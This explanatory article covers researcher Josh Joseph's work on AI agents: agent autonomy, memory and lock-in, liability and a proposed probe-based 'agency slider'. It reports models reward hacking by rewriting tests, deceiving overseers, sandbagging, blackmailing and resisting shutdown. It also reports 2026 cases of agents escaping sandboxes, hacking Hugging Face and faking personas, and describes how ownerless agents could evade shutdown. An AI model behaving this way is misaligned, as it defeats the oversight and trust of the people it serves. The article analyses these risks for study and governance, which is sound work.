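# Josh Joseph on the risks of autonomous AI agents

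## Who is Josh Joseph, and how does he tell an AI agent from a chatbot?

Josh Joseph is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher and the first Chief AI Scientist of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. He studies AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf, such as buying a ticket or writing a program, rather than only answering questions. Much of his work concerns how independently these systems act and how people might measure and limit that independence. The center is a research institute that began at Harvard Law School in the 1990s and focused mainly on internet law. It now belongs to the whole university and also works on AI, under its faculty director, law professor Jonathan Zittrain.

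Joseph has published little on agents so far, and he wrote most of it with co-authors: Seán Boddy, a colleague at the center, and Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas. The arguments in those pieces are as much theirs as his.

### From robots to a law school

Joseph came to the subject through robotics. He studied applied mathematics and mechanical engineering at the Rochester Institute of Technology, then completed a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014, according to his Harvard Law School faculty page, *Joshua Joseph*. In his thesis, *Decision making in the presence of complex dynamics from limited, batch data*, written under Nicholas Roy, he considered a robot that has to act in surroundings nobody understands well. Experts can seldom write down how such surroundings behave, so engineers usually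 let the robot learn a model from data and use it to choose actions. But complicated surroundings require a model with many adjustable numbers, and the engineers may have only a small, fixed batch of past records to set them.

After his doctorate, Joseph built AI systems in finance and the life sciences. He returned to MIT as Chief Intelligence Architect of the Quest for Intelligence, an initiative that aims to understand and engineer intelligence, and co-founded the startup Covariance.ai, where he is Chief Science Officer. Before Harvard's Berkman Klein Center hired him, he had joined its Assembly Program in 2021 and taught with Zittrain at the law school, where he is a Lecturer on Law. The center announced his appointment in July 2025. It asked him to lead work on measuring and guiding the agency of AI systems (roughly, how far they act on their own), develop benchmarks for something other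 than intelligence, and help the center do more AI research in-house.

Joseph spends most of his day looking for new questions about what AI can do and how to govern it, then building and testing techniques to address them, he told *Harvard Magazine* in the interview *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (Farrar, 2026). He called familiar worries such as job loss, misuse and harm to mental health extremely important, but he focuses on what he expects next, a surge of AI agents that people will have to live alongside.

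### Where a wrong answer becomes a wrong action

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot is an LLM that people use through a message box. The user writes something, the model produces a reply, and nothing more happens until the user writes again. An AI agent usually has the same sort of model, but software connects the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The model produces an instruction, such as to click a button or open a file. The software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which produces the next instruction. This cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or gets stuck.

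In *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, Frazier and Joseph (2025) wrote that an agent, unlike a chatbot, takes a series of steps towards a goal with little guidance from its user. For someone buying an airline ticket, a chatbot can explain how to find a cheap fare, while an agent searches the fares, picks a flight and pays for it, though the user may have given it only a destination and a date. They wrote that agents are "supposed to" work this way, which was a sensible hedge because companies were still working on it in September 2025.

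The difference doesn't depend on intelligence, since the chatbot may have as much information about air fares as the agent does. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025), from the same month, treats agency as a property separate from intelligence, with three dimensions: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a Harvard Law School course that Joseph helped teach in spring 2025, also started from the idea of an agent as something that acts for a user. It covered goal-directed systems that plan and carry out long sequences of actions on a user's behalf.

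The same product can be both a chatbot and an agent. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented an agent that used its own web browser. By July, the company had built it into its chatbot, ChatGPT, where users turned it on by choosing "agent mode" from a menu. To tell whether a system is acting as a chatbot or an agent, it helps to ask what it can do at that moment without supervision.

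Ordering lunch illustrates the difference. Suppose a user has a peanut allergy that the system has no record of, and asks for something good from a nearby restaurant. A chatbot replies that the spring roll with peanut sauce is popular. That answer is bad for this user and possibly dangerous, but the chatbot only recommends the dish. The user still has to place the order, which gives them a chance to notice the word "peanut" and choose something else.

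An agent missing the same information may choose the same dish. It then opens the restaurant's site, puts the spring roll in the basket, fills in the address and pays, treating the choice of dish as settled at each step. The mistake becomes an action when the agent submits the order, and by then the user may have been doing something else for ten minutes. Frazier and Joseph describe an agent making this kind of mistake in an article mainly about what agents should remember. In their version, the user told the agent months earlier to forget the allergy, or the agent failed to bring it up in time, and the user ends up in the hospital.

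Designers can make an agent stop for the user at certain steps. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for approval before it submitted an order or sent an email, and to hand over the browser when a site required a password or payment details. But an agent that checks with its user at every step no longer works with minimal direction, and at some point the user could do the task just as easily without it. Any company that builds an agent has to choose these stops without knowing which steps will go wrong.

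The spring roll is a plain mistake, but Joseph worries more about misalignment and loss of control. *Misalignment* means a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. An agent would be misaligned if being rewarded in training for reporting completed orders led it to report that lunch was on the way after the payment had failed. More information about allergies would not fix that agent. *Loss of control* means people can no longer correct or stop a system. For example, the user cancels the order, but the agent carries on ordering and nobody can shut it down.

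Misalignment can occur without loss of control, since someone may notice the false report and switch the agent off. Boddy and Joseph are concerned with cases where the two occur together. They point to tests in which other researchers saw models deceive, blackmail and resist being shut down, and they argue that the possible harm grows as agents become more capable. They also regard misalignment as an ordinary result of how developers now train models, one that a company cannot expect to avoid just by building carefully.

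### Cookies for the class

Joseph's best-known example of an agent at work is much milder. He taught the spring 2025 course with Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock, a senior adviser at the center, and on the first day the three used Operator to order cookies for everyone in the room. OpenAI had just released Operator as a research preview for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. It worked from screenshots of web pages and clicked, scrolled and typed as a person would, so it could order from a shop that had made no special arrangements for it. OpenAI warned that Operator might make mistakes and had difficulty with complicated interfaces such as calendars.

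Joseph (2026) later wrote that the order "went okay". He had to intervene a few times, especially when Operator tried to deliver the cookies to Portugal instead of Massachusetts, where the class was held.

He does not explain how Portugal got into the order or what the other interventions were. Some may have been routine, since OpenAI had designed Operator to hand over to its user for payment. The address was a real error, similar to the one in the lunch order but with lower stakes. If a chatbot had told the students that the law school was in Portugal, they would have laughed and moved on. An agent that makes the same mistake in a checkout form sends a box of cookies across the Atlantic unless someone is watching, as a teacher was this time.

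Joseph called the order an interesting demo that helped to illustrate what might be coming. He did not offer it as a measure of how often agents go wrong, and one supervised order with an early version of one product is too little evidence to estimate that.

### Past the demo stage

By January 2026 he thought agents had passed that stage. He changed his mind mostly because of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, which he had used heavily over the holiday break. A coding agent reads and changes the files of a software project, runs the result and works on whatever fails. Joseph tried Claude Code on several of the center's projects and some of his own, including one that connected Claude to a small robot called Reachy Mini. He was struck by how much less often he had to repair the code himself or redirect the model than he had only a few months before. He saw this as more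 evidence for "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat systems built around researchers' own knowledge.

He then went further and said he believed "pretty strongly" that tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were already better than most of the junior engineers and researchers he had worked with at writing and shipping code and at designing and running experiments. He gives no test results to support this judgment, but he has built AI systems in companies and universities and has had plenty of junior colleagues to compare the tools with.

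He added that the tools still required significant oversight, ways of working that allow for their limitations, and guidance suited to each system's quirks, but that he would say the same about junior engineers and researchers. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that needing supervision disqualifies a coding agent, but it is less useful for judging how much supervision an agent needs, because a senior colleague can read code as fast as a junior engineer produces it.

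Six months later, Sumner (2026) described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* how he used Claude to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from one programming language to another. The original had 535,496 lines, and the translation took 11 days. He estimated that a small team would have needed a year. Jarred Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. He supervised the work throughout, but at its peak the agents were writing about 1,300 lines a minute. To find faults, he relied on Bun's large existing set of tests and on further copies of Claude told to look for them. When something went wrong, he corrected the process that produced the code rather than the code itself.

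In January, Joseph was losing sleep over where, when and how people should bring these systems into their daily lives, and what would follow if they did or did not. He had a practical reason to ask, since the center was planning its own staffing. He thought an organization should neither "pretend we still live in a pre-LLM world" nor resolve never to hire another junior engineer or researcher.

His own experience with Claude Code is reason enough to reject business as usual. The case against a hiring freeze is less obvious, because if agents do a junior's present work better than most juniors, an employer needs another reason to hire juniors. A likely reason is that agents need experienced people to oversee them, and experienced people start out as juniors. Joseph does not make that argument, and he does not say how many juniors an organization should hire or what they should do. He was gloomier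 about individuals. He struggled to see how people who do not deeply embrace the tools could keep up with those who do in most white-collar work, though he hoped this was a failure of his own imagination.

He was also about to teach another class, Harvard Law School's *Debates On Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance*, with Zittrain and Weinstock. It covered the disagreements among people who want AI to advance quickly, people who fear a catastrophe and people who doubt that AI will transform much. He now found ordering cookies a bit boring as an opening demonstration and was thinking of having an agent take the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

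The agents described so far each have a user, someone who wants lunch, cookies or working code. By October 2026 Joseph was also describing agents without one. He told Farrar that some agents are probably better understood as entities than as tools, and that many of them will have no principal, meaning no person or organization that can control them or is accountable for what they do. He believes that such systems "may not generally remain in our (collective) control". He blames this partly on competition between developers and partly on a training process that people often compare to steering the growth of an organism. This is a forecast that goes well beyond anything he saw in the classroom. An approval step like the one OpenAI built into Operator would not help with such an agent, because it would have no user to approve its actions.

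## What harms does he expect from AI agents?

The most extreme case that worries Joseph is an agent with no user. He and his co-authors also write about agents that do something their user never wanted, and agents that obey their user while also serving the company that built them. In any of these cases, it may be hard to work out who should pay for the damage.

### "Something like a new species"

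*Harvard Magazine* published its interview with Joseph on October 15, 2026, under the headline "Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says". The headline is broader than Joseph's own comparison. He told Farrar that if people are heading for a loss of collective control, he finds it helpful to view "independent, self-governing AI agents as something like a new species". That leaves out chatbots and Claude Code, which works under his supervision.

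Farrar had asked him whether coexisting with agents is a choice, since people build them. People do have that choice with an ordinary product, because a regulator can order the maker to recall it, but nobody can recall wolves. A village near a wolf pack guards its sheep and stops leaving food outside. If agents came to run and copy themselves without an owner, people would have to rely on similar measures, aimed at the places agents go and the things they need. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Weinstock gives the example of a bank's website, which could turn away any agent that lacks the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner.

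Joseph, Zittrain and Weinstock teach the subject by comparing it with domesticating animals, and Joseph mentioned two of the comparison's limits. People have moral intuitions about animals that they may not want to carry over to agents. They also tend to picture harm from an animal as one violent act, but he thinks harm from agents may build up slowly from swarms in which each agent poses little risk.

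A bigger problem is that companies design, own and sell agents. A wolf's instincts come from evolution, while an agent's behavior comes from training that a company chose and can change. Deborah DeMott, a law professor who drafted an influential restatement of the American law on acting for others, makes this point in legal terms. Mik (2026) reports in *A Warning on Agentic AI* that DeMott regards such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", not as the legal agent of either. In Mik's reading, the system's ability to operate independently makes no legal difference.

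If DeMott is right, calling agents a species is risky because a species has no manufacturer to sue. Joseph partly avoids the problem by limiting the comparison to agents that nobody controls. An agent running on a hijacked server still had a developer, but the developer may be unable to stop it. The comparison is useful for thinking about how to contain such an agent but misleading about who is to blame for it.

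Farrar also asked why people couldn't just shut dangerous agents off. Joseph replied that someone would first have to trace the harm to a rogue agent, then find the hardware it runs on and whoever is responsible for that hardware, and have a way to force the hardware off. The agent might be in a foreign data center where the United States has no practical enforcement power, on a botnet (a network of other people's computers that someone has secretly taken over), or on anonymous servers rented with cryptocurrency. He called it a "big assumption" that the agent runs in one place at all.

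A model's developer can often stop an agent more easily, though, by closing its account. Many of the most capable models run only on servers that their developers control or rent, so an agent that relies on one of them stops working without that account. Closing an account wouldn't stop an agent whose model anyone can download and run, so how much of Joseph's worry comes true depends a good deal on how capable the downloadable models become.

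### Agents that act against intentions

An agent can do damage long before it is beyond human control. Boddy and Joseph collect test results in which models pursued something other than what people had asked for. Some models found ways to earn a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Some deceived the people overseeing them or deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Others tried to keep their goals from being changed or took extreme measures to avoid being shut down.

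Misalignment also spread in unexpected ways. When researchers trained models further on a narrow set of bad examples, the models began to misbehave in unrelated areas. Misaligned models also passed on some of their traits to new models trained on their output.

Boddy and Joseph believe that ordinary training produces such behavior without anyone making a mistake. This could happen with a coding agent. Developers can't read every line it writes, so they reward it when its program passes a set of tests. An agent that rewrites the tests so that they always pass earns the same reward as one that repairs the program. Training then strengthens whichever of the two the agent did.

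They also argue that the risk grows as agents become more capable. A weak agent that cheats on its tests is a nuisance, but a strong one might copy itself to other machines or disrupt critical infrastructure, and it would be harder to catch.

The evidence for this second claim is thinner. Boddy and Joseph cite Dung's 2023 article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, which came out before companies were selling agents of this kind, and a 2025 paper in which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warn of catastrophic risks from superintelligent agents. The claim is also about how much damage a misaligned system can do, and better models might misbehave less often but do more harm when they do. A skeptic could add that researchers got some of the most frightening results by building scenarios to tempt a model, such as by giving it a goal and then telling it that a replacement was on the way. Such a test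 can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would try this in ordinary use.

Events in 2026 answered part of that objection. In July, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents surprised their developers, according to Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026). Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into other companies during security tests. The Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) describes further cases that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August. In the institute's tests of both companies' systems, agents had created fake online personas to gain improper access to real people and businesses, rather than to imaginary victims in a researcher's script.

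People disagree about what went wrong. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law*, a post on the news site Techdirt, objects to calling the systems "rogue". He says they did literally what the companies had asked, which was to reach a goal by any means necessary. OpenAI's system got out of its sandbox, the closed test environment, by exploiting a software flaw that nobody had yet reported, as many human hackers do. Anthropic blamed human error involving a partner that ran evaluations.

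Both explanations count against the idea of a machine with ambitions of its own. They weaken Boddy and Joseph's argument less, because it requires only that a system pursue something its developers didn't intend. OpenAI presumably wanted to find out how well its agents could do a security task, but the agents tried to get a high score instead.

Still, agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to break into things, so it is hard to draw conclusions from them about an agent that books flights. An escape is also different from resisting a shutdown. Unless someone counts the similar tests in which no agent escaped, nobody can tell whether escapes are becoming more likely as models improve or companies are just running more tests.

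The remedy also depends on the diagnosis. Security engineers would build a stronger sandbox, while alignment researchers would try to train a model that doesn't look for a way out of it. An OpenAI safety researcher told Forlini (2026), in *After months of 'hell,' an OpenAI safety researcher highlights critical steps*, that the two fields are far apart and need to move closer together.

### Agents that serve someone else

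An agent can also do as its user asks and still work partly for somebody else. Frazier and Joseph approach this problem through the agent's memory of its user. This memory typically consists of separate conclusions drawn from past interactions and stored in ordinary language, which the agent consults when it gets a new request.

They ask the reader to imagine a manager who has had the same executive assistant for years. Without being asked, the assistant has memorized the manager's social security number and learned that the manager likes an aisle seat and when it's time for coffee. Then a better job comes up, but the assistant can't come along. Writing everything down for a successor seems like enough, until the assistant texts a reminder to listen to a podcast that the chief executive mentioned a few days ago. The manager had forgotten about it, and realizes that keeping this assistant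 would be worth a lot of money.

An agent that has spent years reading its user's email and credit card statements would be even harder to give up. Unlike the assistant, it belongs to a company, and the company may decide whether its knowledge of the user can be transferred elsewhere.

Frazier and Joseph describe an agent that notices its user goes to the local pub after days with more than three hours of meetings. It starts reserving a table whenever the calendar looks full, though the user is trying to cut back on drinking. The agent could avoid this by asking permission to store each fact, but users would soon tire of the questions and agree to everything, as many do with website cookies. Frazier and Joseph don't conclude that agents should simply remember less.

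In their peanut example, by contrast, the harm came from the agent remembering too little. The user, worried about medical privacy, had it forget the allergy and ended up in the hospital. The would-be non-drinker needed an agent that understood which habits to encourage.

An agent's memories may be about the wrong person. The agent could infer something false about its user from conversations with other people, or a spouse or colleague might be able to add an entry without the user's knowledge. According to Harvard Law School, the *Wall Street Journal* quoted Joseph in a May 2026 article on chatbots that give advice based on old information or on facts that were never about the user.

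Frazier and Joseph's main economic worry is lock-in. If users can't transfer an agent's memories of them to a rival agent, they have to start from nothing, and many will stay with a provider they would rather leave. Frazier and Joseph compare this to when changing phone companies meant getting a new number. They expect providers to argue that an agent's conclusions about its user are proprietary, or that moving them is a security risk.

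Even a right to export the memories might not be enough, because two agents can read the same note differently. One agent's note that a user likes emails to get to the point might become "ignores email niceties" in another agent's memory. Frazier and Joseph therefore suggest that regulators could require providers to let the old agent brief the new one, either by writing a long handoff document or by answering thousands of questions about what each note meant and when it applied. Providers could then compete on how well their agents learn from a rival's. Frazier and Joseph also warn that the old agent might pass on an employer's secrets, and that its provider might train it to be a bad teacher.

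The lock-in may be weaker than Frazier and Joseph fear. Much of an agent's information about a user comes from email, calendars and bank statements, and the user can open the same records to a new agent, which could process years of them quickly. Their argument is more convincing when one company owns both the agent and the email service and can make the records hard for rivals to access. Frazier and Joseph also cover that case, recalling how Microsoft bundled Teams with Office and asking whether regulators should require companies to offer versions of their products without an agent.

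Old memories are a risk even to users who never want to leave, because the longer a company keeps them, the greater the chance that someone will misuse, steal or subpoena them. Frazier and Joseph doubt that users can trust a promise of deletion to cover every backup and training set.

The way agent memory works gives some grounds for that doubt. An agent might infer from a conversation or a pharmacy receipt that a user is allergic to peanuts, and save a note saying so. If the note is deleted but the agent can still read the receipt, it can write the note again. If the company has trained a model on the conversation, there may be no single place to delete the information from. Frazier and Joseph raise deletion as a question but give no measurements of how often it fails, so the size of the problem is unclear.

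Memory gives a provider power over its users, and training gives it a more direct way to use that power. In January 2026, Joseph wrote that the center had a project to detect changes in an LLM's loyalty, which he explained as finding out whether the model is following his instruction or one that its provider trained into it. Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest sensible flight, but the provider has trained the model to favor airlines that pay a commission. The agent books a good flight for $40 more than necessary. The user sees nothing wrong and wouldn't know if last week's update had introduced the preference.

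Joseph argued that developers should build these systems to look out for their users, especially as the capability gap between them widens. A user who can't check an agent's work has to trust that the agent is loyal, so a reliable test of loyalty would be valuable. But he described the project in one sentence, without a method or results.

A loyalty test could show that a model had sided with its provider over a user, but it would also leave the hard question of whether the model was right to. Providers sometimes have good reasons to overrule their users. For example, if someone asks an agent to track down a former partner who has moved away to escape them, the model should follow the provider's instruction to refuse.

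### Who pays for the damage?

Frazier and Joseph ask who would be liable if an agent misrepresented or corrupted information while briefing its successor, but they don't answer the question. For example, the old agent might leave out a user's peanut allergy, and the new one might then order a spring roll containing peanuts. The injured user might blame the old agent's provider for the bad briefing or the new agent's provider for not checking it, and both providers might blame the user for not reading the notes.

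Courts often divide blame among several parties, so this needn't require new law. Evidence could be the harder problem, because the mistake might be anywhere in an exchange of thousands of questions. Regulators could make providers keep a transcript, but that would create another copy of the memories for the user to worry about.

Weinstock, Joseph and Zittrain have approached the wider problem by borrowing from medieval English law on dogs and their wild relatives. As Farrar explains in her article on accountability, they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organization can answer for them. They call low-risk systems with an owner Pomeranians. One example is New York City's chatbot for businesses, which wrongly told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips. The city remained responsible for it.

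A system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first is like a pit bull. It is dangerous, but patients can sue the hospital that uses it. Foxes are agents that have no clear owner and do little harm, while wolves are dangerous agents that nobody answers for. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette that he, Joseph and Zittrain envision thousands of layers of agents reporting to one another, with no way to trace a harm to the person who started them.

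In August 2026, however, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that under the federal hacking law a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing," Masnick reports. He adds that it can be hard to tell which person. The ruling fits DeMott's view of agents as instruments better than it fits the comparison to a wolf.

Farrar presents the Hugging Face breach as one version of the wolf scenario, but the agents were OpenAI's and OpenAI has acknowledged the incident, so they look more like a pit bull that got out of the yard. The case for planning ahead depends on the forecast that real wolves are coming, which Weinstock admits is one of the ideas people find hardest to accept.

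Boddy has since taken the comparison with dogs further. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper that proposes a "digital collar" identifying an agent's abilities and the party responsible for it. Under the proposal, agents with no identifiable owner could become something like corporations, and would need assets or insurance before they could use the open network. The blog names only Boddy among the authors, so crediting Joseph with the proposal would be a guess.

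Joseph and Zittrain made a more modest proposal about responsibility, concerning chatbots rather than agents, in a letter in Issues in Science and Technology's *Reducing the Potential Harms of AI Companions*. They were replying to an article by J. B. Branch on the harm that chatbots do to teenagers. They argue that a chatbot never declares its role to its user. A savings account can't quietly turn into an account for trading with borrowed money, but a teenager may open a chatbot for help with calculus and find some weeks later that it has become a friend or a therapist.

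Under their proposal, a minor would have to choose the chatbot's role at the start of a conversation, and the role would stay fixed until the conversation ended. Each role would come with duties. A tutor would have to correct mistakes and let the student struggle a little. A companion would have to be honest about its limitations, and a chatbot offering therapeutic support might need a licensed human to oversee it. Providers could switch off some roles, such as companion, for users below a certain age. A regulator would have a standard for judging the company because it would know which role the chatbot was supposed to play.

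Other letters in the same collection call for tougher measures. The founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wants a federal ban on emotionally immersive companions for minors, and doubts that any milder rule would reliably protect them. An advocate from Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's online safety, writes that at least three children have killed themselves after turning to AI for companionship. Zittrain and Joseph reply to Branch that blocking access entirely would also do harm, because teenagers need to become fluent with these systems and companies would have less reason to make their chatbots decent. Their own age limits would still effectively ban companions for the youngest users.

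The lock may be hard to enforce. A lonely teenager can choose "tutor" and start talking about loneliness. The chatbot must then either refuse to respond or step outside its role, at a time when a careless answer could do the most harm. The teenager can also end the conversation and pick another role. If the chatbot has the kind of memory that Frazier and Joseph describe, the tutor could have access to whatever the companion learned in an earlier conversation, unless the provider keeps a separate memory for each role.

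## Can an agent's agency be measured and limited?

Boddy and Joseph propose a way to control agents from inside the model. Their September 2025 paper explains how developers might measure an agent's level of agency and reduce it, and what rules regulators could then write. Locking a chatbot into a role, by contrast, restricts it from outside, and a determined teenager can get around that restriction.

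### Clever or independent?

Boddy and Joseph begin by arguing that scores on existing benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, mix intelligence with agency, and that none of these tests measures agency separately. Researchers usually record how many tasks an agent completes, how well it reasons or whether it picks the right tools. Some run much longer tests, such as Vending-Bench, to see whether an agent stays coherent over time.

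Suppose two agents each complete 60 out of 100 office tasks. The first fails the remaining 40 because it misreads spreadsheets. The second could have done all 100, but on 40 of them it stopped to ask a question and nobody answered. They get the same score, but a manager deciding which one to leave running overnight would want to know why each one fell short.

Boddy and Joseph divide agency into three dimensions to separate the two properties. For example, a company might ask an agent to book a restaurant for a colleague's retirement dinner with 40 guests.

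*Preference rigidity* is how consistently a system keeps to its own preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. This agent always picks the cheapest adequate place, and does so here even though the request says the colleague deserves something special. *Independent operation* is how far a system goes ahead without human oversight, making reasonable assumptions where it could have asked. Nobody gave the agent a date, so it checks the office calendar and picks a free Friday. *Goal persistence* is how a system keeps pursuing its goal despite obstacles, changing methods when one fails. The restaurant has no room for 40, so the agent asks about a private room, then tries a hotel, then looks into a lunch.

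The agent could be lower on any of these without knowing less about restaurants. It could stop preferring cheap places, ask for the date, or report back after the first refusal. Most people would be glad that it tried the hotel, but less so if the obstacle it worked around had been the office manager telling it to hold off.

Boddy and Joseph looked at work on agency in biology, philosophy, psychology, law and computer science, and chose the three dimensions that came up most often. They offer these as a starting point and do not claim that three are enough. An earlier paper, *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (2023), tried to measure and control agency in LLMs using four features from the psychologist Albert Bandura: intentionality, motivation, self-efficacy and self-regulation. By that measure, a system that asks for a blue chair has more agency than one that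 agrees brown sounds good. The measure overlaps with preference rigidity but has little to do with whether anyone is supervising the system, which is a large part of what Boddy and Joseph want to know.

### Reading a model from the inside

An LLM handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, it computes a long list of numbers called *activations*, which it revises at each of its many layers. A concept such as "elderly" or "French" may be represented by a particular combination of these numbers, but usually not by a single one.

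A *linear probe* is a formula that detects such a combination by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers set the weights by training the probe on labeled examples, so that the total, called a logit, is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. A standard formula turns the logit into a probability, so a logit of 0 means 50% and a logit of 2 means about 88%.

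*Representation engineering* uses these widespread patterns to monitor and steer a model, without tracing the individual circuits that produce them. Researchers steer the model by adding a second list of numbers, called a direction, to its activations while it is running. Boddy and Joseph cite earlier studies that used such techniques to make models more truthful and less likely to flatter users.

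They build most directly on a chatbot dashboard from Harvard. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined an open model from Meta, LLaMa2Chat-13B, for information about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had no suitable conversations with labeled users, so they generated 13,900 with LLMs playing the users. They added the start of a sentence to each conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained reading probes on the model's activations at the last token of that text. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations kept out of training, depending on the trait.

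Chen and colleagues then trained a second set of probes, for control, on the activations at the end of the user's own message. They added the control probes' directions to ten of the model's layers and asked it 30 questions for each trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. Another LLM, GPT-4, compared the model's answers under opposite settings and matched them to the right settings 93% to 100% of the time. The reading probes were slightly better at detecting traits but worse at steering the model. When Chen and colleagues steered with them instead, GPT-4 matched the answers correctly 80% to 93% of the time.

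The steering also had side effects. When someone asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. The probes were also less accurate with real people. In a study with 19 participants, they were right about age, gender and education 78% of the time after six turns of conversation.

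### The agency slider

Boddy and Joseph want to do for persistence what Chen and colleagues did for age. Each dimension of agency would have its own slider, with a target between -1 and 1. Developers would train the probes on scenarios of several steps that involve the dimension in question. A reader probe would score the model as it worked, and a control probe would supply a direction, *v*. The system would then shift the activations, *h*, along that direction:

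h ← h + αv

The number α determines how far the activations move and which way. A controller adjusts α until the reader's score is close to the target. Boddy and Joseph would shift the activations at the layers where doing so had the most effect in tests. They scale α so that a value of 1 moves the reader's logit by one standard deviation of its values across a standard set of tasks.

The numbers in this example are invented. LLaMa2Chat-13B has 5,120 activations per token at each layer, but suppose a model has only two, with h = (2.6, 1.0). The reader for persistence adds them, so the logit is 3.6. Across the standard tasks, the logit averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, which puts this agent 0.8 standard deviations above average. Boddy and Joseph do not give a formula for turning a logit into a slider score, so this example uses 0.8 as the score.

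The operator sets the slider to 0.2. The control probe's direction is v = (1.5, 0.5). Adding v to the activations raises the logit by 2, which is one standard deviation. The score has to fall by 0.6, so the controller sets α to -0.6. The activations become (2.6 - 0.9, 1.0 - 0.3), or (1.7, 0.7). The logit is now 2.4 and the score is 0.2.

The push would probably have less effect in a real model, because later layers keep processing the shifted numbers and may undo part of the change. If the new score were 0.35, the controller would try a stronger push, perhaps an α of -0.8, and measure again.

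Boddy and Joseph compare the slider to a volume dial. They suggest that an agent in critical infrastructure could have low rigidity and low independence but high persistence, for reliability. A research assistant might have more independence but low rigidity, so that it stays responsive to its user.

The infrastructure setting is a little worrying. A persistent agent at a power station would keep working on a fault until it had fixed it, which is why operators would want one. But an engineer who told it to stop would also be an obstacle to the repair, and the operators would rely on the agent's low independence to make it obey. That works only if adjusting one trait doesn't change the others. Chen and colleagues assumed that their model represented each trait separately, and they listed this assumption as a limitation. If persistence and independence share part of a direction in the model,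 raising one will also raise the other.

### Rules built on a score

Boddy and Joseph describe four ways to regulate agents once their agency can be measured. One is to require developers of high-risk agents to test them before release, as carmakers crash-test cars. The tests would put an agent under adversarial conditions and check that it remained controllable and within its permitted level of agency.

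Regulators could set different limits for different domains. A very capable agent might have to run at low agency in a hospital but could have more freedom when planning holidays. Boddy and Joseph would tie these limits to a common classification of risks, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act. Without a shared measure, they argue, regulators have only broad categories, which may be too strict for some systems and too lax for others.

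Their third proposal is insurance priced according to a system's agency. A company running a high-agency system in a sensitive domain would pay more unless it added safeguards. Regulators would set a minimum level of cover and require companies to disclose their risks, and insurers would push companies to adopt safeguards, as they pushed carmakers to adopt airbags. But insurers would need records linking agency scores to losses, and those can't exist until someone has measured agency in agents that people use, so insurance would probably have to come after the testing.

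Finally, hard ceilings would bar anyone from developing or deploying a system above a set level of agency. Boddy and Joseph compare them to emission standards and to proposed treaties that would cap the computing power used to train a model. An inspector could estimate computing power from the number of chips and how long they ran, but would need access to the inside of the model to check an agency score.

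All four uses require a score of 0.2 to mean much the same in every model. Boddy and Joseph expect their units to ensure this, but the units alone seem unlikely to do so. Each model has its own activations and needs its own probes, and the standard deviation measures how much that model's readings vary. Grading on a curve has the same problem, since a B at one school may be worth an A at another. Regulators would have to tie the scale to behavior, for instance by counting how many refusals each agent goes through before it gives up on the dinner.

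Another weakness of ceilings is that the slider adjusts a model while it runs but leaves the stored model unchanged. Anyone with their own copy could remove the slider or use it to raise the model's agency. A ceiling could therefore restrain a company that runs its own model, but not the ownerless agent on a botnet that Joseph worries about. To cover downloadable models, regulators would have to limit the highest level of agency that a model can reach.

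### Leaving agency out

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more drastic approach called "Scientist AI", a system with no agency at all. It would explain the world from observations but never act to please people or pursue an ideal. They think it could help with scientific research and protect people against misaligned agents. Asked about the retirement dinner, it might estimate how likely each restaurant was to have room for 40, but someone else would have to make the booking.

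Boddy and Joseph share the concerns behind this idea, but they expect companies to keep building agents anyway. They present the slider as a step towards reducing the same risks while keeping some of the benefits of limited agency.

An agent with all three sliders set to -1 still wouldn't be a Scientist AI. That setting only marks a low level of agency, and any goals the model had acquired in training would still be there if the sliders failed. Bengio and colleagues want to build a system that never has such goals. The drawback is that people who want a restaurant table booked will use an agent instead. Or they could connect a Scientist AI to a web browser, have it predict which click would get them a table, and let the software carry out the click, which would come close to making it an agent.

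### What would the probe detect?

Boddy and Joseph hypothesize that probes can measure and control agency, but they report no experiment. They say the approach needs testing across domains and kinds of agent, and they appear not to have published such a test since. Chen and colleagues' work suggests that a university group could make a first attempt.

Detecting persistence would be harder than detecting a user's age, though. Age is a single fact that a few remarks may reveal, whereas persistence appears only over many steps, and someone has to label the examples. An agent that submits the same form five times might be persistent or just stuck.

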